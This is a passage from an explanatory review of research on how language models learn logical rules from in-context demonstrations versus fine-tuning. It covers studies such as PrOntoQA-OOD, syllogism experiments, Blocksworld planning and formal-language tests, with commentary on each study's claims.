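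Adding examples of the missing operations, equal to about 0.015% of the data, generally fixed even the harder failures. There are 456,976 four-letter strings, so for strings of that length this would be about 70 examples. The researchers take this as further proof that the models depend on their training data, but a model that needs so few examples is probably reusing much of what it learned before.

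The larger dispute is whether any of this applies to large models. The Alignment Forum post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* criticises a common argument in which researchers admit that language models do impressive things, show that similar techniques fail on a toy problem, and conclude that the impressive results aren't what they seem. The same caution applies to favourable results. Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, objected to broad claims about mathematical ability from a study that also trained models from scratch, because the study's problems were extremely unnatural. Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, thinks that whether chains of thought are "really" reasoning is the least interesting question about them.

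Zhao and colleagues answer part of this objection by training models with up to 3 billion weights and fine-tuning Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the same tasks, with similar declines in all of them. However, they acknowledge that the tasks lack the richness of natural language and that nobody outside the developers knows what the largest models were trained on. In their theory, performance depends on the distance from the training data, which implies that a model trained on text about thousands of procedures should generalise much further than one trained on only two. The experiments are more relevant to fine-tuning on one narrow family of problems, which can evidently teach a model the family's statistical cues along with its rules.

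### What a failed test shows about newer models

Rewording a rule without changing its logic still affects recent models' answers. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B on deduction problems before and after rewriting the rules in equivalent forms. For example, "everyone who is good at soccer joins the club" is equivalent to "everyone either isn't good at soccer or joins the club". Accuracy fell by as much as 20 points, and the models changed their answers on 21.1% to 37.5% of the problems.

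Liu and colleagues found that rewriting a question in an equivalent form caused about 20 percentage points more answer changes than repeating the same question, so random variation isn't the main cause. Explaining the equivalences in the prompt hardly helped. Gemini went from 67.7% to 70.4%, and Qwen went from 66.9% to 66.1%.

They also argue that the rewritten problems aren't simply harder, because o3's answers changed almost equally often from right to wrong (12.5%) and from wrong to right (10.8%). But those figures compare two rewritten versions. Accuracy fell between the original and the rewritten problems, so more answers must have gone from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Extra difficulty may well explain part of that fall, since most people would also find the second soccer sentence harder to use.

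A model can also fail because it misreads the problem. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven openly available models could tell if a set of constraints, such as "either Ann is on the blue team or Bob is on the red team", could all hold together. Scores were similar across six fixed wordings of the constraints. When a language model rewrote each constraint as a short story paragraph, so that the tested models had to extract the same logic from the story, accuracy fell by about 25 points.

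The study also found that Llama-3.3-70B used a simple shortcut, which was to usually answer that all the constraints could hold together. It gave this answer for 88.3% of the problems where they couldn't. This shortcut gave it 93.3% accuracy on one set of solvable problems with 50 constraints, but when Es-sebbani and colleagues checked the solutions it offered for those problems, none worked. Asking for a solution that a program can check is therefore a better safeguard against such shortcuts than scoring yes-or-no answers.

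Edits that change the right answer give more direct evidence of memory. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) changed single logical words in FOLIO problems, such as "or" to "and". When the right answer stayed the same, Gemma3-27B's accuracy rose by 3.6 points and Qwen3-4B's barely moved. When the right answer changed, Gemma lost 23.3 points and Qwen lost 22.7. Gemma gave the old answer to 27.5% of these problems and Qwen to 15.9%. FOLIO has three possible answers, so about half of random errors would match the old answer by chance. Memory therefore probably explains only some of the loss. On a set of puzzles about the order of objects, Qwen lost 0.3 points and gave the old answer 3.4% of the time.

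Average accuracy can also stay steady while individual answers change. After two edits that left the right answer unchanged, Gemma's overall FOLIO accuracy was almost the same as before, but its answers to about 27% of the problems with two such edits had switched between right and wrong. The percentages suggest that only 26 problems had two such edits, so the 27% figure is rough.

If the altered problem is clear and its answer key is correct, a failure beyond random variation shows that the model doesn't apply the rule reliably to every form of the problem. The model may still grasp the rule, because even a sound method can fail when the wording is hard to follow or the proof is long. The 2026 studies tested finished models, so these failures don't show what demonstrations or fine-tuning contributed. Xie and colleagues came closer to measuring this by testing Llama on its training puzzles,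 with and without small changes, at several points during fine-tuning. As training went on, the model memorised more of the puzzles, but among the puzzles it solved, the share it got wrong after a small change fell.

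## Whether demonstrations teach new rules or call up known ones

A demonstration could teach a model a rule it didn't have, which *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls task learning. Or it could just show the model which of its existing rules to apply, which the paper calls task recognition. For example, film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" can show a model that the task is to judge sentiment, even if the labels are on the wrong reviews.

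Recognition has a simple mathematical form. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes a line of work in which the demonstrations D are evidence about a hidden task c. The model's answer y to a new problem x is then an average over the tasks it knows, weighted by how well each fits the demonstrations:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_c p(y \mid x, c)\, p(c \mid D), \qquad p(c \mid D) \propto p(D \mid c)\, p(c)$$

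Here p(c) is the weight the model gives task c before any demonstrations. If that weight is zero, no number of demonstrations can raise it.

If demonstrations mainly call up known rules, a model should be able to apply many rules that its prompt doesn't demonstrate, and mistakes in the demonstrations should do little harm. If they teach rules, the model should need a demonstration of each one, and mistakes should mislead it. The answer could differ between rules or between models. In the 2023 paper, even small models could recognise tasks, and this ability didn't improve much with size or more demonstrations, while task learning improved with both.

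### Six rules of deduction and four models of 2023

Saparov and colleagues' 2023 study, the source of the wumpus problems, was the first to test these predictions for logical deduction. Their dataset is PrOntoQA-OOD. OOD stands for "out-of-demonstration", because the test proofs differ from the proofs in the prompt. It covers six rules, illustrated here with problems in the same style.

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion |
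|---|---|---|
| Implication elimination (modus ponens) | Sterpuses are transparent. Wren is a sterpus. | Wren is transparent. |
| Conjunction introduction | Max is a wumpus. Max is shy. | Max is a wumpus and shy. |
| Conjunction elimination | Max is a wumpus and shy. | Max is shy. |
| Disjunction introduction | Max is a wumpus. | Max is a wumpus or a gorpus. |
| Disjunction elimination (proof by cases) | Max is a wumpus or a gorpus. Wumpuses are shy. Gorpuses are shy. | Max is shy. |
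| Proof by contradiction | Everything that is a wumpus or a gorpus is shy. Max is not shy. | Max is not a wumpus. |

Proof by cases and proof by contradiction are harder because they need a temporary assumption, such as that Max is a wumpus.

The invented words matter because *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022), which introduced the original PrOntoQA, found that the models it tested relied heavily on real-world knowledge when reasoning. The problems can also contain distractors such as "Lempuses are loud", so a model can't produce a proof by copying out all the premises. A program checks every step, but some later studies that use the dataset drop this check. *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment* (2025), for instance, turns the proofs into true-or-false questions.

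Each prompt contained eight demonstrations with complete proofs. The four models, FLAN-T5, LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, ranged from 11 billion to 540 billion weights. When the demonstrations used the same rule as the test problem, GPT-3.5 did best, and size otherwise predicted accuracy poorly.

Saparov and colleagues then tested each rule with demonstrations of only the other rules. The models could still use four of the six rules, but generally needed explicit demonstrations for proof by cases and proof by contradiction. Proof by cases has no substitute rule, but GPT-3.5 solved some of the contradiction problems by using modus tollens instead, which goes directly from "wumpuses are shy" and "Max is not shy" to "Max is not a wumpus". Nothing in the prompt demonstrated modus tollens, so GPT-3.5 must have learned it in training.

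When the demonstrations were short, accuracy also fell as the test proofs got deeper. It tended to fall even when the demonstrations were as deep as the test proofs, so much of the drop came from the difficulty of long proofs. The results for width, the number of statements that one step joins or separates, depended on the rule. Models were fairly good at picking one item out of a longer conjunction, perhaps because English text contains many lists, but only GPT-3.5 could build longer conjunctions than the ones in its demonstrations.

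The models often produced composed proofs, which use several rules, after seeing only demonstrations of single rules. They sometimes did better this way than after seeing demonstrations of composed proofs.

### Why matching demonstrations can be worse

One reason is that a model can imitate the wrong feature of a demonstration. When the demonstrations contained distractors, GPT-3.5 sometimes copied the test problem's distractors into its proof, apparently because it had learned to restate premises. Single-rule demonstrations may also make each rule easier to see than a long proof that uses each rule once.

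*Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization* (Levy, Bogin and Berant, 2022) gives a further reason not to rely on similarity when choosing demonstrations. It tested models on semantic parsing, the translation of sentences into small programs, using programs with new structures. Often no available example was close enough to the new problem. Choosing varied demonstrations that together covered the necessary parts improved accuracy substantially.

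But demonstrations of separate skills don't reliably help models combine them. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), adding these demonstrations lowered accuracy on the harder combined tasks, such as replacing words with their opposites and also swapping them. Demonstrations of the combined task consistently helped across models. A model may follow one of the simple demonstrations instead of combining the skills. The 2023 result for composed proofs therefore looks specific to those proofs, or to rules the models already knew well.

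Saparov and colleagues contrast in-context learning with supervised learning, where they say it's always best to train on the same distribution as the test. They didn't fine-tune any model to test this, and based the contrast on what earlier work led them to expect. The claim isn't always true of supervised learning. BERT did slightly better on ordinary SimpleLogic problems of depth 6 after training on data with one statistical cue removed than after training on ordinary data.

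Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, fine-tuned six very small models on PrOntoQA-OOD, but they included all six rules in the training data, so the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning on some rules helps with others. All six models exceeded 90% on the four easier rules without demonstrations in the prompt. Results on the harder rules were erratic. On proof by cases, one model with 270 million weights rose from 41% to 66%, while one with 135 million fell from 19% to zero.

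They also tested 23 models with matching demonstrations and concluded that proof by cases requires roughly 1.1 billion weights. But the 270-million-weight model scored 41%, which makes that threshold doubtful.

### Demonstrations with mistakes in them

Putting deliberate mistakes in demonstrations tests more directly what a model takes from them. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt and models of up to 175 billion weights. Random labels usually lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

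Some random labels are correct by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried demonstrations in which every label was wrong. In three of the four cases they examined, the wrong labels kept at least 92% of the gain from correct demonstrations. In the fourth, the model GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no demonstrations.

Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the demonstrations' input text with random sentences from elsewhere lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most settings. When the models predicted labels in the usual way, replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points. So the models relied on the demonstrations for the kind of text and the possible answers, and much less for the pairing between them. This is strong evidence that demonstrations call up known rules in tasks like judging sentiment. It doesn't settle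 the question for proofs, because a label doesn't show the steps for reaching it.

In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) corrupted the reasoning instead. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had done poorly. Each prompt contained three demonstrations. In the invalid version, the demonstrations had wrong reasoning steps but correct final answers. One treated "not not True" as "not True", on the grounds that English doesn't allow multiple negatives.

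On average, demonstrations with valid reasoning gave the highest scores, those with invalid reasoning gave slightly lower scores, and those with only answers gave lower scores still. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that published demonstrations for at least three of the tasks already contained errors. One gave the product of −61 and −3 as 123 instead of 183.

If Codex had taken its logic from the demonstrations, false rules should have hurt it badly. It probably drew on what it already knew and used the demonstrations as a cue to write out steps. But the demonstrations with false rules also contained correct guidance. The one about double negatives, for example, correctly explained that one starts with the innermost brackets and applies "not" before "and" and "or". The average also comes from only one model, and results differed widely between tasks, so valid steps may still matter for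 some kinds of problem.

*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) had found much the same on school mathematics problems. Overall, the models' solutions looked no different after invalid demonstrations than after valid ones. Incoherently worded steps did considerably more harm than invalid reasoning, so the models did use the demonstrations as a guide to how a solution should proceed.

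All these tasks were at least partly familiar to the models. A model that knows how to subtract can ignore a bad demonstration of subtraction, but this doesn't show that it would ignore a good demonstration of something new.

### Towers taller than the ones demonstrated

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) asked in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* whether demonstrations could teach a general procedure. They used Blocksworld, a planning problem in which the model must rearrange blocks into a required order. In the simplest version, all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single tower, so the model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the stated order.

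Stechly and colleagues compared prompts of different generality on 261 problems that required towers of three to 20 blocks. The demonstrations showed towers of two and three blocks. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| Solved Blocksworld problems without explanations | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
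| Each move justified by the rules of planning | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| A method for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| A method for single towers only | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

With every prompt, accuracy dropped sharply as the towers got taller. Someone who understood the method would have little trouble with a tower of 10 blocks, so the drop is good evidence that the models hadn't learned it as a general procedure.

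Stechly and colleagues' scores don't support what they also claim, that only the narrowest demonstrations preserve much of the gain. The general method, which solves any Blocksworld problem by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the towers, raised GPT-4's score from 3.8% to 51.3%. For Claude, it worked better than the narrower method. Explaining a usable procedure seems to have mattered more than how closely the demonstrations resembled the test.

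They found similar limits on other tasks with GPT-4-Turbo. The model often gave the right letters in the wrong order or number when asked to join the last letters of a long list of words. The exception was a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it, where accuracy stayed above 90% until the puzzles reached 31 steps.

The demonstrations account for little of the coin result. The score was 95.7% with only the cue "let's think step by step", 98.9% with correct demonstrations and 96.8% with incorrect ones. On the letter task, the scores were 52.5%, 51.1% and 48.1%, in the same order. Demonstrations made a clear difference in one version of an arithmetic task, where the prompt explained that every intermediate result was a single digit. The score there was 42.8% with the cue and 69.3% with demonstrations.

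The arithmetic task also allowed a check on the cause of failure. Every model that Stechly and colleagues tested solved all 118 possible single steps, so they conclude that long problems failed because the models hadn't learned the procedure, and not because small errors accumulated. That goes a little too far. In a long expression, a model also has to find the right bracket and copy the rest correctly. If it did all this with 98% reliability, it would get through 20 steps only about two-thirds of the time, since

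$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

### Demonstrations in newer models

As models have improved, demonstrations have become less useful for familiar problems. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested models including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 on school and competition mathematics. They first found that common evaluation software misscored some answers because it took the last number in the output as the answer. Models without demonstrations (zero-shot) usually put their answer in a box and sometimes wrote more after it. Correcting the error raised zero-shot scores considerably.

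Their first comparison is unfair in the other direction because it corrects only the zero-shot scores, but their later comparisons correct the few-shot scores too. In most of these, the stronger models did as well or better with no demonstrations as with eight, and this held across several standard methods of choosing the examples. The few improvements on school mathematics were around 0.2 points. Older or weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B and the smallest Llama 3.2, still gained significantly from demonstrations, which fits the older studies that found large benefits.

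When Cheng and colleagues also replaced half the words in the demonstrations with "XXX", Qwen2.5-72B did as well as before, and sometimes slightly better. They conclude that strong models tend to ignore demonstrations. This may be true for mathematics the models can already do, but it doesn't follow that they would ignore demonstrations they needed. Demonstrations with solutions by stronger models worked better than the usual ones, and in a few settings better than the zero-shot prompt.

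Demonstrations can also lower the scores of newer models. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark in Southeast Asian languages, reports notably worse results on mathematics and science with three demonstrations than with none. The demonstrations gave answers without steps, which probably led the models to skip their own reasoning. On question answering and summarising, where format matters more, demonstrations helped most models. In *Absurd World* (2026), which changes the rules of everyday situations, DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% without demonstrations and 88% to 98% with them. With demonstrations, it also scored slightly below 100% under ordinary rules, so conflict with real-world knowledge can't fully explain the drop.

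*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports some exceptions. A single demonstration gave several DeepSeek-R1 models their best scores on a hard mathematics competition, while two or three often lowered their scores. The largest improvement was 467% over a prompt that asked for a direct answer. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, the direct score must have been below 18%, and much of the gain may have come from getting the model to reason at all.

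Logic proofs are a more relevant exception. In *The promise and limits of LLMs in constructing proofs and hints* (2025), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 wrote better propositional proofs with demonstrations than without. The proofs had to suit a particular teaching program, so the demonstrations may have shown the models its conventions as well as helping with the logic. By contrast, FineLogic's few-shot prompts improved Llama's results on some logic tests and worsened them on others.

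Developers' advice is also mixed. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for o3 and o4-mini, recommends trying a prompt without examples first and adding some only if the output has complex requirements. It warns that examples that don't match the instructions can produce poor results. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers its 2026 models, is more favourable to examples, recommending them for controlling format, tone and structure and saying that they also improve accuracy. It advises varying them so that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns, the same problem as GPT-3.5's copying in 2023.

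### Rules that a model hasn't learned

A rule that conflicts with a model's training is a better test of learning than another familiar mathematics problem. Small networks can learn to use demonstrations of tasks outside their training, as Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found with linear functions. Each task was a hidden list of 10 numbers, w, and each demonstration paired an input x with the output

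$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{10}x_{10}$$

The network had to work out w from the demonstrations well enough to predict the next output. We can picture each w as a direction in 10-dimensional space. Goddard and colleagues trained networks only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed line, then tested them on all directions. When the angle was below about 120 degrees, the networks did well only on the kinds of task they had trained on. When it was larger, they did about equally well on all directions, even those nearly opposite the centre of the training region.

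Pure recognition can't explain this, because a perfect Bayesian learner that gave no weight to directions outside the training region would always choose one inside it. But the networks generalised this way only after very broad training. In 10 dimensions, a region extending 120 degrees from its centre contains about 94% of all directions, so only a small part of the space was left to generalise to. All the tasks were also linear functions, whereas a new rule of inference may have a quite different form from the familiar ones.

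Researchers testing large language models have mostly stated unfamiliar rules in the prompt instead of demonstrating them. This should make the task easier, because the model doesn't have to infer the rules. CosmicAI's *Exploring the question “Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning…”* describes a 2026 study of 11 models that had to work out what short computer programs do. In one version, the researchers swapped the meanings of symbols such as "+" and "−". In another, they gave the operations new symbols from a rare ancient script, so the models still had to follow the stated rules, but the symbols had no familiar meanings to conflict with them.

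Only Gemini 2.5 Pro was reliable across the three kinds of question, and it failed when the programs had nested loops or other complicated structure. Such programs are also hard to follow under the usual rules, so those failures may have little to do with the new meanings. Most of the models in the study couldn't reliably follow a rule even when the prompt stated it, though Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025 and newer models may do better.

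A stricter design keeps the problem the same and changes only the rule. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (2026) does this for modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly", and gives credit only if the model is right under both versions of the rule. Under each rule, each answer is correct equally often, so a model can't score well by associating a rule with an answer.

Supplying a rule can help one model more than another. In *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026), models had to derive conclusions from large collections of category definitions, such as those of medical terms. Adding the inference rules to the prompt consistently helped Qwen3-32B but had much less effect on o4-mini, probably because o4-mini had already learned the rules in training.

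Familiarity with a rule's purpose can also keep a model from following the rule exactly. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models write proofs in a small formal language with its own rules. Many of the models got a rule's purpose right but its workings in that language wrong. For instance, they inferred A from "A and B" without applying the rule as the language defined it. OpenAI's models from GPT-5 onwards were among the few exceptions.

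## Demonstrations and fine-tuning compared on the same logic tasks

Most studies test either demonstrations or fine-tuning, with different models and problems, so their results can't show which method generalises further. A few researchers have compared both methods using solved examples of the same task. Fine-tuning usually generalises as well as demonstrations or better, but its advantage depends heavily on how many examples each method uses and on how the test problems differ from those examples.

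### What a fair comparison holds equal

A comparison of demonstrations and fine-tuning should use the same model for both. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, criticise an earlier study that compared GPT-3, given demonstrations, with a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model 500 times smaller. GPT-3 handled unfamiliar data better, but this may have been because of its size.

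Both methods should also get the same examples and a fair chance to use them. Ghosh and colleagues point out that some studies gave the two methods different numbers of examples, and that others stopped fine-tuning after one pass through the data. Compute is harder to equalise, because fine-tuning uses a large amount once, while demonstrations increase the compute needed for every later question.

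The scoring shouldn't favour whichever method teaches the answer format better. One solution is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers instead of scoring the text it writes.

Mosbach and colleagues compared demonstrations with fine-tuning on OPT, a family of open models with 125 million to 30 billion weights. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They gave each method 16 examples and repeated the experiment with 10 different sets of examples. The out-of-distribution test, HANS, has pairs of sentences that share most of their words, like "The judge thanked the actor" and "The actor thanked the judge". A model that treats shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other will get many of these pairs wrong.

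The table shows fine-tuning's lead over demonstrations on HANS, in points, after training on RTE, a standard dataset for this task. A negative number means that demonstrations did better.

| Fine-tuned model | Against demonstrations in a model of the same size | Against demonstrations in the 30-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | −11 |
| 350 million | 1 | −9 |
| 1.3 billion | 2 | −8 |
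| 2.7 billion | 3 | −8 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 2 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 3 |
| 30 billion | −2 | −2 |

The last column reproduces the older finding that a small fine-tuned model looks much worse than a large model with demonstrations. The deficit disappears when the models are the same size. With MNLI, a larger training dataset, fine-tuning led by 9 points at 6.7 billion parameters and by 8 at 13 billion, and the two methods tied at 30 billion.

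We can learn little from the ties between small models, because both methods often did about as well as always giving the most common answer. Fine-tuning's lead depends on when training stops. The table uses the version of each model that did best on in-distribution problems. When Mosbach and colleagues instead picked the version that did best on HANS, smaller fine-tuned models generalised well too, but this used the test itself to improve the test score. They found that 50 out-of-distribution examples were enough to identify a good version, but a researcher with 50 such examples could also put some of them in the prompt.

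### Sixty-four forms of syllogism

The most detailed comparison on logic is *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024). It uses syllogisms, which have two premises that share a term. For example, "All siameses are cats" and "Some felines are not cats" together imply that some felines are not siameses.

Each premise takes one of four forms: "All a are b", "Some a are b", "No a are b" or "Some a are not b". The terms can appear in four arrangements, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible pairs of premises, called schemas. At least one conclusion follows from 27 of them (assuming every category has members), and nothing follows from the other 37. The model had to choose from nine options: the eight possible conclusions and "Nothing follows".

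Bertolazzi and colleagues tested the base version of LLaMA-3 8B, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, under four conditions. In the zero-shot condition, it reasoned briefly in writing before answering, without demonstrations. In two others, it saw five demonstrations, either of the same schema as the test problem or of other schemas, and answered directly. In the last, they fine-tuned it on all 64 schemas. The demonstrations and training problems used invented words such as "schluiev", but the test problems used real ones.

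| Method | All 64 schemas | Something follows | Nothing follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 30.31 | 70.74 | 0.83 |
| Five demonstrations, other schemas | 29.58 | 67.53 | 1.85 |
| Five demonstrations, same schema | 33.39 | 77.16 | 1.39 |
| Fine-tuning | 96.25 | 94.94 | 97.13 |

The overall gap between fine-tuning and same-schema demonstrations is 63 points, but most of it comes from one kind of problem. Weighting each kind by its share of the schemas gives

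$$\frac{37}{64}(97.13 - 1.39) + \frac{27}{64}(94.94 - 77.16) \approx 55.4 + 7.5$$

About 55 of the 63 points come from problems whose correct answer is "Nothing follows". A program that always gave that answer would score 57.8% on the whole test, far more than the model scored with demonstrations.

### Why the model wouldn't answer "Nothing follows"

In the same-schema condition, whenever nothing followed from the test premises, the answer to all five demonstrations was "Nothing follows". The model almost never gave that answer, even though it only had to copy it from the demonstrations.

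A theory from psychology, the atmosphere heuristic, may partly explain this. In this theory, people choose a conclusion that sounds like the premises. A negative premise leads to a negative conclusion, and a premise about "some" leads to a conclusion about "some". The heuristic never produces the answer "Nothing follows", so given "Some dogs are pets" and "Some pets are cats", it produces "Some dogs are cats", which doesn't follow.

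Without demonstrations, the heuristic matched 83% of LLaMA's wrong answers on problems where nothing follows and 63% on the rest. It also matched 92% of the valid conclusions LLaMA gave, compared with 62.5% of all valid conclusions. With same-schema demonstrations, it matched 48% of wrong answers on problems where nothing follows and 32% on the rest. The demonstrations seem to have weakened LLaMA's reliance on the heuristic without teaching it to reject every conclusion. After fine-tuning, the heuristic matched none of the errors on problems where nothing follows, but only a handful of errors remained.

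The model may have been biased against answering "Nothing follows" rather than unable to tell when that answer was correct. The assistant version of LLaMA-3 8B got 30.28% of these problems right with no demonstrations and no training on syllogisms, compared with 0.83% for the base model. Its accuracy on the other problems was also higher, at 78.15% compared with 70.74%, so it wasn't just answering "Nothing follows" more often at random. People also find these problems hard, averaging about 41% in the studies that Bertolazzi and colleagues cite.

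### Belief, contradictions and extra premises

People tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones, regardless of validity. To test for this belief bias, Bertolazzi and colleagues wrote 270 valid syllogisms with false conclusions. An example in the same style is "All pines are flowers, and all flowers are cars, so all pines are cars."

Without demonstrations, LLaMA's accuracy on valid syllogisms was 70.74% when the conclusion was believable and 52.59% when it wasn't. With same-schema demonstrations, the figures were 77.16% and 73.09%. After fine-tuning, accuracy was slightly higher on unbelievable conclusions than on believable ones, at 99.38%. Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that only fine-tuning overcomes the bias toward believable conclusions. But most of the gap also disappeared with demonstrations, although the change from written reasoning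 to direct answers may have caused this.

A second measure supports their conclusion better. When the right conclusion was unbelievable, the model gave a believable one instead 22.1% of the time without demonstrations, 22.9% with same-schema demonstrations and 4.3% after fine-tuning. Demonstrations of other schemas raised the figure to 38.9%. Another language model classified conclusions as believable or not, and its labels matched human judgement about 93% of the time.

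The models could name several options, and an answer counted as correct if it included any valid conclusion. This scoring favors answers that list several options, so Bertolazzi and colleagues also counted contradictions. LLaMA contradicted itself in 1.1% of its answers without demonstrations, 3.1% with same-schema demonstrations and 0.3% after fine-tuning. Pythia-1.4B, the smaller model they tested, did so in 73.9% of its answers after fine-tuning, usually by writing "Nothing follows" alongside a conclusion. Its accuracy of 92.97% is therefore misleading. In its best run, it scored 78.59% when only the first option counted.

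LLaMA scored 91.88% on this stricter measure after fine-tuning and 31.41% with same-schema demonstrations, so the ranking is unchanged. But demonstrations came fairly close to fine-tuning on believable problems that have a valid conclusion, where the model has to find that conclusion (72.96% against 81.11%).

To test longer problems, the researchers replaced a premise such as "All a are b" with the chain "All a are c" and "All c are b". The training problems and demonstrations still had two premises. This test is smaller because only 28 schemas contain an "all" premise. All its problems use invented words.

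| Method | Two premises | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 44.64 | 39.64 | 31.79 |
| Five demonstrations, other schemas | 39.29 | 40.48 | 37.98 |
| Five demonstrations, same schema | 53.69 | 46.90 | 49.52 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.05 | 94.17 | 85.36 |

Accuracy fell by 14 points between two premises and four with fine-tuning, and by four points with same-schema demonstrations. Bertolazzi and colleagues take the larger drop as a sign that the fine-tuned model may be matching patterns rather than applying rules. The fine-tuned model was still 36 points more accurate with four premises. Some of this lead probably comes from "Nothing follows" again, because that is the correct answer for nine of the 28 schemas. If the model with demonstrations got all of those wrong, its 49.52% accuracy would mean it solved about 73% of the others.

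The study's main limitation is that fine-tuning covered every schema. The test changed the words and sometimes added premises, but never required the fine-tuned model to work out a schema it hadn't practised. A model could do well on two-premise problems by learning the right answer for each of the 64 schemas. Learning from demonstrations of other schemas was harder, so the fair comparison for fine-tuning is the condition with same-schema demonstrations. Fine-tuning the model on some of the 64 schemas and testing it on the rest would measure transfer to new schemas.

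Demonstrations of a simpler kind of problem also helped little in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), a study of inferring hypotheses that explain observations. Eight demonstrations with category hierarchies as deep as the test problem's improved results on the deeper problems, but eight with single-level hierarchies brought no significant improvement. Saparov and colleagues' models depended less on matching demonstrations, probably because they had already learned most of the rules.

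### When both methods get the same examples

LLaMA saw five demonstrations per question but up to 6,400 fine-tuning problems, one for each schema in each of up to 100 rounds. The most closely matched experiment gave both methods the same examples in the same order, though its task wasn't logic. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) taught Llama3-8B to sort pairs of whole numbers below 100 into two classes, "Baz" and "Rud", using up to 200 examples of each. A straight line separates the classes when the pairs are plotted as points on a grid.

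The two methods learned at similar speeds and reached similar accuracy over all 10,000 possible points, but they led to different mistakes. With demonstrations, the model tended towards a rule it probably knew from pretraining, which was to compare the two numbers and see which is larger. This tendency was weaker with fine-tuning. When the demonstrations strictly alternated between the classes, the model ignored the numbers and gave every new point the label that came next in the pattern.

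That makes the syllogism result more puzzling, since nearly the same model failed to copy "Nothing follows" from five demonstrations in a row. The prompt's ending, "Given the premises I choose the following option(s):", may have contributed by nudging the model towards naming a conclusion.

Confavreux and colleagues also found that fine-tuning pushed the model's internal states into two clusters, one for each label, while demonstrations preserved more detail about the individual numbers. They predict that this loss of detail will hinder transfer to other tasks. Their experiments don't test the prediction, because all the test points came from the task the model had just learned.

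Ghosh and colleagues did include an out-of-distribution test in their 2026 comparison, which used formal languages, or sets of strings defined by exact grammar rules. In one language, a certain part of a string must be either "3 1" or "1 2 3", and other rules determine how such parts combine. Formal languages let the researchers control exactly how the test differs from the examples, and the models are very unlikely to have seen the strings in pretraining.

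The researchers tested 18 models from six families, with 0.5 billion to 13 billion weights. They gave both methods the same strings, up to 1,024 or as many as fitted in the prompt. They used the best of up to 50 passes for fine-tuning and the best number of repetitions of the examples for the prompt.

To score a model, they made incorrect strings by adding, deleting or replacing one symbol in a correct string. A model that has learned the language should find the correct strings more probable. The score is

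$$\text{AUC} = P\big(\text{loss}(s) < \text{loss}(s')\big)$$

where s is a random correct string, s′ is a random incorrect one, and a lower loss means a higher probability. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The comparison takes place within one method at a time, so it doesn't matter that fine-tuning and demonstrations produce different losses overall.

On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning scored higher than demonstrations for most models, and the gap grew with the number of examples. With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, average scores by model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Demonstrations came close to fine-tuning in only a few models, including Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

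For the out-of-distribution test, Ghosh and colleagues altered one to five grammar rules. For instance, the part that could be "3 1" or "1 2 3" could now be "1 3 2". In-context learning and fine-tuning performed about equally on this test, and both did well only on the language with one altered rule.

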